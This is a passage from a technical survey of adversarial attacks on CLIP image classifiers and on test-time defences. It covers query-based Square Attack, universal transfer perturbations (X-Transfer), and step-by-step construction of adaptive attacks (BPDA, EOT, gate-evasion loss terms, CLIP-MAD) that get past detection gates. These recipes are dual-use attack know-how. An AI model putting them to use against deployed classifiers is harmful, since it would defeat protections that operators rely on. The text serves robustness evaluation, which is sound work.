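An attacker with the public weights can compute $\phi(x)$ for any image. If a service returns all the probabilities, each query gives one linear equation for the unknown vector $(w_k-w_j)/\tau$. ViT-B/16 embeddings have 512 dimensions, so 512 sufficiently varied images determine this vector, and the same queries work for every pair of classes. The attacker can then compute the cross-entropy gradient without learning the prompt.

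If the service rounds its probabilities, the attacker needs more queries and gets only an approximation. The method also requires an unchanged image encoder and a fixed text prompt, as in AdvPT, so it doesn't work directly on TAPT, which tunes new prompts for each image.

### Square Attack and the query limit

A query reveals much less than a gradient. One gradient gives the slope for all 150,528 colour values of an image, whereas an attacker who estimated it by changing one value at a time would need about 150,000 queries for a single PGD step. Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, avoids gradients altogether and searches at random. For an ℓ∞ budget it works like this:

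1. Stripes: the attacker covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, every colour channel moves up or down by the full budget ε, at random.
2. Size: the attacker chooses the size of the next square. Squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule.
3. Proposal: the attacker places the square at a random position and sets each colour channel inside it to ε above or below the original, with one random sign per channel.
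4. Query: the attacker submits the image and computes the margin loss from the scores.
5. Decision: if the loss has risen, the square stays. Otherwise the attacker restores the previous version.
6. Repetition: the attacker returns to the second item until the classifier gives a wrong label or the query limit runs out.

If the first squares cover 5% of a 224 by 224 image, their sides are 50 pixels long, shrinking to about 18 pixels after the schedule has halved the area three times. Large squares make rapid progress at first, and small ones refine the result. The attack always uses the full perturbation budget for the same reason that PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient.

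The query limit is the counterpart of the number of steps in PGD. AutoAttack normally gives Square Attack 5,000 queries per image, but an image still classified correctly after 5,000 may be misclassified after 20,000. A tester who wants a tight bound should therefore set the limit as high as computing time allows. To find out how a particular service would fare, a tester might instead use the number of queries it permits before blocking an account.

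Square Attack also needs scores precise enough to show small improvements. Suppose "cat" leads its only serious rival by 0.10 in cosine similarity at τ = 0.01. Its probability is 99.995%, and a square that reduces the lead to 0.08 lowers the probability to 99.97%. A service that rounds to one decimal place shows 100.0% in both cases, so the attacker can't tell that the square helped, and the search stalls. A randomised defence changes the scores between identical queries, so the attacker may keep a square that only seemed to help. Repeating each query and averaging the scores reduces this error but uses up the query limit faster.

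If the service returns only a label, the random search can't tell which changes help, because every query returns "cat" until the attack succeeds. Attackers can instead start from an image that CLIP doesn't classify as a cat, such as a picture of a dog, and move it gradually towards the cat picture while keeping the label wrong. The attack succeeds if the image gets within ε of the original cat picture. Each query shows only whether the label is still wrong, so a search that stops early may end far outside a budget of 4/255 even when an adversarial image exists within it.

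### Surrogates and universal perturbations

In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target. They compute a change to the image on a surrogate, a model they run themselves, and hope that the target reacts in the same way. Many transfer attacks on CLIP also use a universal perturbation, a single pattern $\delta$ that the attacker computes once and then adds to every image.

The choice of surrogate strongly affects how well an attack transfers. *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024) computes universal perturbations on several image-and-text models and measures how well they disrupt retrieval on COCO. A perturbation computed on a CLIP model with a vision transformer succeeded about 95% of the time on that model. On a CLIP model with a convolutional network, it succeeded 64% of the time in one direction of retrieval and 73% in the other. On four models from outside the CLIP family,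 the success rate was between 14% and 36%. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations from convolutional surrogates transfer poorly to vision transformers, while those from vision transformers work on convolutional networks. The RAP test of AdvPT used a convolutional surrogate that was not trained on captions, which may be why undefended CLIP kept about three quarters of its accuracy.

### X-Transfer

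Attackers usually compute a pattern on several surrogates at once, because a change that fools many models is more likely to fool another. The cost grows with each surrogate, since every update needs a gradient from all of them. Huang and colleagues designed X-Transfer to draw on a large pool of CLIP encoders while using only a few at a time. They built pools of 16, 32 and 64 public encoders, and each update selects 4, 8 or 16 of them. One update has four steps:

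1. The attacker gives each encoder $i$ a priority, $R_i + \sqrt{2\ln n/n_i}$. Here $R_i$ is a running average of the encoder's recent losses, $n_i$ is how often the attacker has selected it, and $n$ is the total number of selections.
2. The attacker selects the encoders with the highest priority and computes the cosine between the embeddings of each image with and without the pattern. This cosine is the loss, and it is high when the pattern has failed to fool the encoder.
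3. The attacker changes the pattern by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers the average cosine, and keeps it within 12/255.
4. The attacker updates $R_i$ and $n_i$ for the selected encoders.

The first term of the priority favours encoders that are still hard to fool, and the second favours those that the attacker has rarely tried. The loss needs no labels and works for encoders with embeddings of different lengths. The pattern is complete after one pass over ImageNet, which takes about 1,250 updates in batches of 1,024 images.

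Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on nine CLIP encoders that were not in any pool, including five of OpenAI's. They define the success rate as the share of clean accuracy that the pattern removes, so a rate of 63.4% on a model with 70% clean accuracy leaves 25.6% robust accuracy. The next table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the nine encoders. C-PGC is the method from *One Perturbation is Enough*, in its best version.

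| Attack | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | ImageNet | Car models | Average of 8 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-PGC | 63.7 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 51.6 |
| X-Transfer loss, one surrogate | 72.7 | 19.2 | 31.2 | 26.3 | 48.4 |
| X-Transfer, pool of 16 | 86.6 | 46.8 | 56.0 | 52.1 | 69.2 |
| X-Transfer, pool of 32 | 86.9 | 50.4 | 62.8 | 60.0 | 73.6 |
| X-Transfer, pool of 64 | 87.6 | 57.1 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 75.6 |

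Most of the gain comes with the first 16 encoders. Doubling the pool to 32 adds 4.4 points on average, and doubling it again adds 2.0. Huang and colleagues credit the success mainly to their rule of favouring encoders that are hard to fool, but their own comparison suggests that variety matters more. With the pool of 16, selecting encoders at random gives 66.9% and the full rule gives 69.2%, compared with 48.4% for a single surrogate.

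The loss matters too. Combining the same pool with the loss from ETU, an earlier attack designed for CLIP, gave an average of only 48.2%, slightly below ETU's own 49.8%. A tester who adds surrogates to a poorly chosen loss may gain nothing and wrongly conclude that the target resists transfer attacks.

The attack also takes little compute. With one encoder selected from the pool of 16 for each update, it took 0.3 days on a GPU and was about as successful as with all 16 used for every update, which took 8 days.

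These success rates apply to a budget of 12/255, three times the largest budget in most tests of CLIP. The attack also uses one pattern for all images, which restricts it heavily. Schlarmann and colleagues found that a white-box attacker who computes a separate change for each image can reduce undefended CLIP's accuracy to 0.0% at 2/255. Accuracy under X-Transfer is therefore a very loose upper bound on white-box accuracy. The results do show that an attacker can do serious damage without having seen the target, its prompts or the images to be attacked.

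Huang and colleagues also made patterns without a fixed ℓ∞ budget, using a penalty to keep them small. Between the pool of 16 encoders and the pool of 64, the average success rate rose from 74.0% to 89.7% with ℓ2 patterns and from 49.9% to 96.0% with patches. However, they used a weaker penalty for the larger pools, so some of the increase may come from larger patterns rather than more encoders. They report that both kinds of pattern work better than ℓ∞ patterns against adversarially fine-tuned encoders.

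In the targeted version, the attacker picks a sentence and moves every image's embedding towards it. With the pool of 64, CLIP assigned an average of 80.4% of images to the attacker's sentence across eight datasets and ten sentences. CLIP could choose the sentence only because the testers had added it to the class list. A user whose list doesn't contain it would see ordinary misclassifications, or perhaps none.

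### What public weights give the attacker

Huang and colleagues kept every encoder used by their targets out of the pools, so that the attacker had no access to the target. Real attackers have no reason to follow this rule. Two of the systems in the same paper, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, use OpenAI's public ViT-L/14 encoder. Anyone who reads their documentation can compute an attack on that encoder without access to the language model behind it. The pattern from the largest pool lowered LLaVA's caption scores on COCO by 29.6%, a drop that probably understates what such an attacker could achieve.

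How closely the surrogate matches the target depends on the defence. Prompt tuning and many test-time defences leave CLIP's image encoder unchanged, so the attacker has an exact copy of it. Adversarial fine-tuning changes the encoder, which makes the original CLIP a poor surrogate, as Schlarmann and colleagues showed in their LLaVA tests. This protection depends partly on the attacker lacking a closer surrogate. The training recipes and ImageNet are public, so an attacker could fine-tune a similar encoder and use that instead.

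### Can secrecy protect CLIP?

Huang and colleagues consider black-box attacks more realistic than white-box ones, mainly because companies often hide the weights of the models they deploy. An attacker who can't obtain the gradients can't run PGD on the deployed system. In *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) use CLIP and two other models to check the labels of automatically altered test images, so they have to consider attacks on CLIP. They suggest that "gradient masking and other simple techniques" can protect it in production, and say that it is highly resilient to black-box attacks.

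The white-box evidence comes from FGSM, which takes a single gradient step and is much weaker than PGD. The black-box claim fits poorly with X-Transfer's success rates from two years later, although X-Transfer's perturbation budget of 12/255 is a severe test.

Liu and colleagues argue that most widely used systems of this kind build on public models such as CLIP, which gives potential attackers white-box access to the encoder. A company that hides its own copy still can't recall the copies other people have downloaded. Attackers don't need to compute perturbations themselves, since Huang and colleagues have released a collection of universal ones.

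Even perfect secrecy wouldn't make the classifier more robust, because attackers can still find its adversarial images by querying it or by using a surrogate model. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, proposed for cryptography in 1883, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A good key is hard to guess and easy to replace. CLIP's weights can't serve as a key because they are public. A learned prompt is easier to replace, but a label-free attack doesn't need it, and a few hundred detailed answers from the classifier may reveal its effect.

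Secrecy can still help the operator of a service. Rounded scores, strict query limits and an unpublished fine-tuned encoder all make an attack harder, and may stop people with little time or skill. To measure this benefit, a tester should use the best attack a realistic outsider could run. For a service built on public CLIP, that outsider has the original weights, other public encoders and as many queries as the service allows. A transfer attack from an ordinary ImageNet classifier represents a much less capable attacker.

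## Tests in which the attacker does not know the defence

Most of the high accuracies in recent papers on test-time defences come from tests with defence-unaware attacks. In these tests, the tester computes the adversarial images on plain CLIP and then passes them through the defence.

### One attack, two classifiers

Let $F$ be plain CLIP and $G$ the defended system, which combines $F$ with whatever the defence does to the pixels, the embedding or the prompt. The tester searches for

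$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_F(x+\delta,\,y)$$

and then checks whether $G$ classifies $x+\delta^*$ correctly. An adaptive attacker would use the loss of $G$ instead of $L_F$. In the defence-unaware test, nothing in the search depends on how $G$ responds.

In these tests, the attack is white-box for plain CLIP but a transfer attack on the defended system, with plain CLIP as the surrogate. The surrogate is unusually close to the target because both normally share an encoder, but the attacker never sees the target's gradients or outputs. The measured accuracy may therefore be a loose upper bound on the defended system's robust accuracy.

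A paper's wording can hide the fact that the attacker does not know the defence. Xing and colleagues write under their main results table that the attacker knows the weights and gradients of "the deployed model", but they mention only in the main text that the attacker has no access to the user's test-time operations. Malik and colleagues call their attacker white-box, then explain that the attack "does not observe the defensive intervention".

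### False stability and the TTC gate

TTC's gate relies on the unusually small movement of attacked images' embeddings under weak noise, which Xing and colleagues call false stability. With stronger noise, they found, these embeddings move disproportionately far. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Noise: TTC changes every colour value by a random amount of up to 4/255. Call this change $n$.
2. Drift ratio: it measures how far the embedding has moved, relative to its original length:

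$$\rho = \frac{\|\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|}$$

3. Gate: if the ratio is at least 0.2, TTC keeps the noisy image and makes no further change.
4. Counterattack: if the ratio is below 0.2, TTC starts from the noisy image and takes two PGD steps that push the embedding away from $\phi(x)$, keeping the total change within 4/255.
5. Averaging: it combines the initial noise with the results of the two steps, giving them weights of 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%.
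6. Classification: plain CLIP classifies the resulting image.

Xing and colleagues write the drift ratio as τ, which papers on CLIP often use for the temperature. For an embedding of length 10, TTC counterattacks if the noise moves the embedding by 1.5 (a ratio of 0.15), but leaves the noisy image as it is if the noise moves the embedding by 2.6 (a ratio of 0.26).

The counterattack uses the same loss as a label-free attack, so it doesn't target the correct class. It helps if the attacked image lies in a small region of images that CLIP misclassifies, but it can make CLIP misclassify an image that it would otherwise classify correctly.

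The theoretical explanation for false stability is incomplete. Xing and colleagues argue that PGD follows the direction in which the encoder is most sensitive, and that random noise has almost no component in that direction. With 150,528 colour values, the cosine between random noise and any fixed direction is typically about 0.003. But this also holds for clean images, so it doesn't explain why noise moves an attacked image's embedding less than a clean one's. The measurements are better evidence. They cover 100 random images from each of 16 datasets, though the only attack tested was PGD on plain CLIP.

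Xing and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.2 by looking at clean images alone. They also varied it, with these average accuracies in percent:

| Threshold | Clean | Robust at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61.63 | 4.56 |
| 0.10 | 61.46 | 18.14 |
| 0.20 | 59.75 | 39.17 |
| 0.30 | 54.18 | 43.89 |
| 0.40 | 47.75 | 44.52 |

With a threshold of 0.05, TTC leaves most attacked images uncorrected, and its robust accuracy falls to almost zero. At 0.40, it counterattacks many clean images, and its clean accuracy is 14 points lower than that of undefended CLIP.

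### TTC's results on 16 datasets

Xing and colleagues compared TTC with other defences that need no training, using ten-step PGD to attack CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder. Anti-adversary changes the image to strengthen CLIP's current prediction, Hedge Defense raises the loss for all classes at once, and TTE averages CLIP's outputs over nine flipped and cropped versions of the image. The table gives average robust accuracy in percent.

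| Defence | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.70 | 0.09 |
| Random noise | 3.86 | 0.06 |
| Anti-adversary | 12.01 | 0.53 |
| Hedge Defense | 13.81 | 1.19 |
| TTE | 33.28 | 7.79 |
| TTC | 39.17 | 20.63 |

Random noise of up to 4/255 hardly helps, even against an attack of only 1/255, so the counterattack steps provide nearly all of TTC's gain. TTE comes close to TTC against the 1/255 attack, but its results have a standard deviation of about four points between runs.

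TTC reduces clean accuracy by different amounts on different datasets. At 1/255, the average loss is 1.76 points, but accuracy on ImageNet drops from 59.69% to 49.39%. Clean ImageNet images move unusually little under noise, so the gate wrongly classifies many of them as attacked.

For the attack at 4/255, Xing and colleagues raised the number of counterattack steps from two to five, and clean accuracy on ImageNet fell to 34.00%. They recommend no more than three steps when the attack's strength is unknown. So the defender adjusted the defence to the attack's strength, while the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

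TTC (test-time counterattack) was also added to fine-tuned encoders, again with an attacker who had the encoder's weights but didn't know about TTC. At an attack budget of 1/255, average robust accuracy rose from 26.54% to 29.06% for TeCoA and from 20.00% to 33.85% for FARE. Only the starting figures were measured against an attacker who knew the whole system. An attacker who knew about TTC might exploit the counterattack and even push accuracy below those figures.

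In their supplement, Xing and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the defence. They give a loss that includes a simplified counterattack and suggest that PGD on this loss may break TTC, but they report no accuracy under such an attack.

### What other papers assume about the attacker

Later defences build on TTC and mostly assume the same attacker. *FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes TTC's gate to compare the drift ratio at two levels of noise, 4/255 and 32/255. If the ratio rises by more than 0.32 from the lower level to the higher, the defence treats the image as attacked and applies a full counterattack. Otherwise it normally applies a weaker one. It then averages CLIP's predictions over flipped and cropped versions of the image, as TTE does. The attacker has full access to the model's weights and gradients but does not know about any test-time defence.

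MAC, the defence in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, counterattacks both the original image and a randomly altered copy, then averages CLIP's scores for the two. Its gate uses a slight rotation, shift or rescaling instead of noise, sometimes with blur or a colour change, and the counterattack is stronger when the embedding moves further. The main tests use PGD on frozen CLIP, but the paper also reports an attack on the whole defence.

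The same paper tests two defences, TAPT and R-TPT, that tune CLIP's prompt for each image. R-TPT adjusts the prompt to make CLIP's predictions more certain. The attacks on both used frozen CLIP, so the attacker did not have the tuned prompt or know how the defence would produce it.

The next table gives the main results as average accuracies in percent, without and with the defence. TAPT ran on ViT-B/16 and the others on ViT-B/32.

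| Defence | Attack | Budget | Datasets | Without | With | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | PGD-10 | 1/255 | 16 | 2.70 | 39.17 | No |
| TTC | PGD-10 | 4/255 | 16 | 0.09 | 20.63 | No |
| FPT-Noise | PGD-10 | 1/255 | 16 | 2.70 | 55.11 | No |
| FPT-Noise | AutoAttack | 1/255 | 16 | 0.07 | 56.86 | Probably not |
| ReACT-CLIP | PGD-10 | 4/255 | 12 | 0.07 | 61.04 | No |
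| TAPT | PGD-100 | 4/255 | 10 | 0.0 | 12.3 | No |
| R-TPT | PGD-100 | 4/255 | 10 | 0.0 | 37.5 | No |
| MAC | PGD-100 | 4/255 | 10 | 0.0 | 45.2 | No |
| MAC | PGD-100 through MAC | 4/255 | 10 | 0.0 | 17.5 | Yes |

The entry for FPT-Noise under AutoAttack is "probably not" because Deng and colleagues describe the attacker's knowledge only for PGD. MAC's two rows have the same budget, number of steps and datasets, and including the defence in the attack removed more than 60% of the measured robust accuracy.

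### When a stronger attack does less damage

When an attack targets the system under test, a longer search or a better loss should normally lower accuracy. When the attacker does not know the defence, accuracy is often higher under the stronger attack. For example, AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of undefended CLIP to 0.07%, compared with 2.70% for ten-step PGD, but FPT-Noise scores slightly higher under AutoAttack than under PGD.

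In a larger example, Malik and colleagues tested seven test-time defences on nine datasets at 4/255, using 100 steps of PGD and ten steps of CW. All seven were more accurate under PGD, the longer attack. AOM's accuracy was 61.07% under PGD and 52.23% under CW, while MAC's was 48.64% and 32.45%. The two attacks also use different losses, so the number of steps may not fully explain the difference. But a longer search can exploit details of plain CLIP that the defence then changes, and it may produce images that the gate can detect more easily.

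AutoAttack is much less useful when the attacker does not know the defence. The first of its four attacks makes plain CLIP misclassify nearly every image, so the other three have few images left to attack. Square Attack also never queries the defended system.

*When CLIP Sees More* tested four defences under five attacks on the same datasets. MTA combines the embeddings of many altered copies of an image. Every attack reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy to 0.1% or less. The table gives accuracy with each defence, in percent.

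| Attack | R-TPT | MTA | TTC | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-100 | 37.5 | 25.8 | 6.8 | 45.2 |
| AutoAttack | 43.4 | 32.5 | 8.4 | 47.4 |
| CW (ℓ2) | 41.4 | 31.7 | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| DI | 20.8 | 14.5 | 5.1 | 21.3 |
| PGD-100 through MAC | 36.2 | 29.8 | 2.4 | 17.5 |

All the attacks except CW had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. CW makes a small change, measured in ℓ2, that is just enough for plain CLIP to misclassify the image. TTC corrected many of the CW images but very few of those from PGD-100. As a result, it is slightly ahead of R-TPT under CW but 31 points behind under PGD-100. A ranking of test-time defences can therefore depend almost entirely on which attack the tester ran on plain CLIP.

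### Reasons to test this way

Many attackers won't know the defence, as Malik and colleagues argue. A user who runs TTC privately can also change its threshold or number of steps without telling anyone. Adversarial images already in circulation are an even clearer case, because attackers made them before the defence was installed and can no longer change them in response.

Some of these defences also add little running time. *When CLIP Sees More* reports 0.06 seconds per image for plain CLIP, 0.08 for TTC and 0.14 for MAC. Even modest protection against careless attackers may justify the extra time.

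The protocol also saves testers a lot of computing time, because they can attack each image once and run the result through every defence. An adaptive attack has to rerun the defence at every step. R-TPT takes 6.73 seconds per image, so a 100-step attack would take at least 11 minutes per image, or about four weeks on one GPU for the 3,669 images in the OxfordPets test set. MAC is fast enough to make an adaptive attack practical.

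### How an attacker can get past a hidden defence

An attacker may find it easy to learn about the defence. The code for TTC, MAC and ReACT-CLIP is public, so an attacker can download each one and attack it offline. The attacker may not know which defence a user has chosen, but the candidates are similar. Most add noise, alter the image slightly or push its embedding away from where it started.

The DI attack, which uses random resizing, can weaken MAC and R-TPT without the attacker knowing that either defence exists. When computed on plain CLIP with the same budget, step size and number of steps as PGD, it cuts MAC's accuracy from 45.2% to 21.3%, close to the 17.5% under the attack that includes MAC. R-TPT also loses almost half its accuracy.

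A test of MAC's components suggests why random resizing works so well. Removing MAC's slight rotations, shifts and changes of scale lowers its robust accuracy under PGD from 45.2% to 6.0%, while removing blur, noise or colour changes lowers it by at most three points. MAC thus relies heavily on an ordinary PGD attack fitting one exact position and size of the image. DI prepares the attacked image for other sizes, which removes part of that advantage. MAC also uses these geometric changes to set the strength of its counterattack, so a weaker counterattack may explain some of the drop to 6.0%.

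An attacker can also exploit TTC's gate by looking for an image that fools CLIP and has a drift ratio above 0.2. TTC would then add only random noise, which alone gives 3.86% accuracy at 1/255. This attack may fool CLIP less often than ordinary PGD because it must meet both goals within one perturbation budget. Xing and colleagues didn't test it, so the size of any drop is unknown.

An attack may pass the gate without being designed to. Deng and colleagues report that TTC's accuracy at 1/255 falls from 39.17% under PGD to 6.89% under AutoAttack. When they put TTC's gate into FPT-Noise, its accuracy fell similarly, from 46.72% to 10.38%. FPT-Noise with its own gate shows no such drop, which suggests that TTC's gate is the cause.

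However, Malik and colleagues report much higher accuracy for TTC under AutoAttack, averaging 32.4% on the nine datasets that both papers used, compared with 6.3% in Deng and colleagues' table. Deng and colleagues' table also contains at least two suspicious entries. Its figures for Hedge Defense are identical to those for undefended CLIP on all 16 datasets, and it lists AOM's accuracy under attack on Country211 as 29.20%, which is higher than its clean accuracy of 12.90%. TTC's weakness under AutoAttack therefore needs an independent test.

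An attack designed against one defence can also work on another. The attack through MAC lowers TTC's accuracy from 6.8% to 2.4%, although it doesn't take TTC into account. This may be because MAC and TTC both push embeddings away from their starting point. R-TPT and MTA work differently, and the attack harms them no more, or only slightly more, than ordinary PGD does.

### Claims that the protocol supports

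A defence-unaware test supports a claim about a particular set of images. Xing and colleagues found that, with TTC, CLIP correctly classifies 39.17% of test images after ten-step PGD on plain CLIP at 1/255. That figure is useful to users who expect such images. Adding results from several attacks, including DI, would be more informative, because attackers who don't know the defence may still use different methods.

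Poor results in these tests are more conclusive than good ones, because an attacker who knows the defence could use the same images and do at least as well. Anti-adversary and Hedge Defense keep about 1% accuracy or less at 4/255, even though the attacker did not take them into account, so both can be rejected at that budget without an adaptive test.

The protocol doesn't allow a fair comparison with fine-tuned encoders. Xing and colleagues report that TTC scores 12.6 points higher than TeCoA at an attack budget of 1/255, but the attacker knew the whole TeCoA system and only part of the TTC system.

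A defence-unaware attack does not measure the defended system's robust accuracy once a stronger attack within the same budget is available. For the ten datasets in *When CLIP Sees More*, the lowest robust accuracy at 4/255 is 17.5% for MAC, 2.4% for TTC and 20.8% for R-TPT. R-TPT's figure is the highest, but only MAC has been tested against an attack designed for it.

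## How adaptive attacks on CLIP defences are built

In an adaptive attack, the attacker treats the defence as part of the classifier. They know every step of the defence, including its thresholds and settings, and design the attack after these are fixed. Only the threat model limits the attacker, for example through a perturbation budget of 4/255. If the defence uses random noise, the attacker knows the noise distribution but not the values that will be drawn.

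Three papers on ordinary image classifiers set the standard for adaptive attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed how to attack defences that give the attacker useless gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned such lessons into advice for testers. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen defences and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one must be tuned to the defence it targets.

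Croce, Gowal and colleagues applied the standard to test-time defences for ordinary classifiers in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). "Adaptive" here describes the defences, which change with each input. Under careful attacks, none was significantly more robust than a fixed classifier. Some weakened the classifier they were meant to protect, while taking more computing time.

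A similar result would be worse for CLIP, because most test-time defences for CLIP start from the original encoder, whose accuracy under attack at 4/255 is close to zero. Some of the older defences start from an adversarially trained classifier, as Xing and colleagues point out for Hedge Defense, so the training still offers some protection if the defence fails.

### The defence in general form

Many of these defences combine a noise-based gate with a correction that takes several steps. The gate measures the drift ratio $q(z)$ of the submitted image $z$, as in TTC, but may average it over several samples of noise. The correction starts from random noise $c_0$ and takes $T$ steps of size η that push the embedding away from $\phi(z)$:

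$$c_{i+1} = \Pi\Big(c_i + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_c\,\|\phi(z+c_i)-\phi(z)\|\big)\Big)$$

CLIP then classifies $z + c_T$ if $q(z)$ is below a threshold $q^*$, and $z + c_0$ otherwise. With one noise sample, two steps and a threshold of 0.2, this is TTC without its final averaging. DOC, the defence in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, has much the same form, but it averages over several noisy copies and measures angles instead of distances. Each of its correction steps also includes part of the previous movement and a random component at right angles to the gradient.

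### Differentiating through every step

The most direct attack runs the defence and CLIP as one program and computes the gradient of the whole. If the defence applies the steps $D_1$ to $D_T$ before CLIP classifies the result $u$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_z L = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_T^\top \,\nabla_u L(u,y)$$

Here $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives showing how each output of step $i$ changes with each of its inputs. Standard software computes this product automatically. This method works well for flips, small rotations, blurring and averaging, whose outputs all change smoothly with the pixels.

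The gate uses a threshold, and the correction uses a sign function. A tiny change in the image normally doesn't change the output of either, so both have a slope of zero except at the jump. The software therefore treats the correction $c_T$ as a constant and returns a gradient without any warning. That gradient shows how CLIP reacts to a changed pixel, but not how the defence reacts.

An attacker can replace the sign function with a smooth one, such as $\tanh(u/s)$ with a small $s$. But every correction step contains a gradient, so differentiating through the step requires second derivatives. The attack must also keep the intermediate results of all $T$ steps in memory.

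### BPDA: a substitute for the backward pass

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for steps with missing or useless slopes. The attacker runs the real step $D$ forwards, but uses the slopes of a simple substitute $\tilde D$ on the way back:

$$\nabla_z L(D(z),y) \;\approx\; J_{\tilde D}(z)^\top\,\nabla_u L(u,y)\Big|_{u=D(z)}$$

The usual substitute for the defence is the identity, $\tilde D(z) = z$. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix, which drops out of the chain rule, so the attacker takes CLIP's gradient at the defence's output image and uses it to update the submitted image.

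Suppose a defence rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 8. Values of 101 and 102 both become 104, so the true slope is zero and PGD leaves the value unchanged. With BPDA, the attacker computes the gradient as if rounding changed nothing. If CLIP's gradient at 104 points towards a lower value, two steps take the original from 101 to 99, which rounds to 96, so a change of two levels in the submitted value changes the rounded value by eight.

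BPDA with the identity suits steps whose output closely follows their input, but it can mislead the attacker if the defence reacts strongly to the attacker's change. Suppose that raising a colour value by one level makes the correction lower it by two. The value falls by one level overall, but BPDA treats this as a rise of one, so the attacker moves the value in the wrong direction.

For the gate, a smooth switch is a better substitute:

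$$g(z) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\kappa\,(q^*-q(z))\big)}, \qquad \tilde D(z) = z + g\,c_T + (1-g)\,c_0$$

With κ = 40 and $q^*$ = 0.2, an image with a drift ratio of 0.15 gets 88% of the correction, and one with a ratio of 0.26 gets 8%. The attacker can now use the gradient to find which pixel changes would open or close the gate. DOC's gate already has this smooth form, so an attacker can differentiate it directly.

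### EOT: averaging over the noise

A randomised defence gives a different gradient each time. Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the single gradient with an average over $S$ sets of random choices $r_s$:

$$\nabla_z\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(G(z;r),y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\nabla_z L(G(z;r_s),y)$$

The number of samples needed depends on how much the noise affects the gradient. Suppose the true slope for one colour value is +1, and single estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 5. One estimate has the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging three samples raises this to 64%, averaging 25 raises it to 84%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%.

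Running an attack for many steps partly makes up for using few samples, because each step draws new noise and the errors tend to cancel out over time. An attack with few steps and few samples does not get this benefit.

### A loss term for the gate

The smooth gate has a weakness of its own. At a drift ratio of 0.4, the image gets only 0.03% of the correction and the gate's slope has almost vanished, so the gradient no longer tells the attacker how to move the measurement. Attackers therefore often add a term that rewards them directly for moving it to the side that the defence considers clean. For TTC, clean means a high drift ratio:

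$$L_{\text{adapt}}(z) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} L(\tilde G(z;r_s),y) \;-\; \lambda\,\max\big(0,\;q^*+m-q(z)\big)$$

Here $\tilde G$ is the defended system with its smooth substitutes, $m$ is a small safety margin and λ sets the weight of the gate term. With $m$ = 0.02, an image with a ratio of 0.15 has a penalty of 0.07λ, which falls to zero once the ratio reaches 0.22. Above that ratio, the attacker uses the whole budget to cause misclassification.

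With a weight of λ = 1, the attacker will probably make a wrong answer even more wrong instead of getting past the gate. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, once CLIP is confidently wrong, every further 0.01 of the wrong class's lead in cosine similarity adds about 1 to the cross-entropy loss. Removing the whole penalty of 0.07 therefore improves the attacker's objective no more than 0.0007 of extra lead does. A larger λ helps, as does capping the classification loss once a wrong class leads clearly.

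The attacker also has to know which side of the threshold counts as clean. The text of *Diversifying Counterattacks* describes a high drift score as a sign of an attack, but its formula applies the strongest correction at low scores, as TTC does. An attacker who relied on the text would push the score in the wrong direction and overestimate the defence's robustness. Building the attack from the defender's code is safer.

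Put together, one step of an adaptive attack on a gate-and-correction defence looks like this:

1. Draw $S$ sets of random numbers for the gate's noise and the start of the correction.
2. Run the actual correction forwards with each set, using the smooth gate.
3. Compute the gradients backwards, with a substitute wherever the true slope is useless.
4. Average the gradients and add the one from the gate term.
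5. Change the image by a step in the direction of the signs, and project it back into the budget.

After the last step, the tester runs the finished image through the unmodified defence, with its hard threshold and new random numbers. The substitutes only guide the search, so an image that fools the smooth version but not the real defence does not count as a successful attack.

### CLIP-MAD and the assumption behind the gate

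*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports that six recent test-time defences for CLIP fail under basic adaptive attacks and that their published robustness is substantially overestimated. Each defence measures something that is supposed to differ between clean and attacked images, then keeps or changes plain CLIP's prediction based on the result.

The paper then attacks this assumption with CLIP-MAD, short for "manipulating assumed difference". The method widens the range of attacked images so that the measurement no longer separates them from clean ones. It avoids computing the gradient through the full defence, which takes a lot of computation, and it can be combined with existing attacks to strengthen them. Across 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of a varied set of test-time defences.

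Defenders usually check their measurement on images from PGD attacks on undefended CLIP. A threshold may separate those images from clean ones almost perfectly, but the attacker had no reason to make them look clean. If an attacker can produce misclassified images on both sides of the threshold, the defence must either correct every image, which lowers clean accuracy, or leave some attacked images uncorrected, wherever the threshold is set.

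CLIP-MAD's low cost also weakens the case for defence-unaware tests as a way to save computing time.

### ATAC and TTC under Lure and Avoid

Su and Balogh (2025) proposed *ATAC*, a defence that measures how an image's embedding changes when the image is transformed, and then attacked it themselves. ATAC makes five copies of the image, one flipped horizontally and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. The differences between the copies' embeddings and the original embedding are called drifts. The drifts mostly point the same way for an attacked image but scatter for a clean one.

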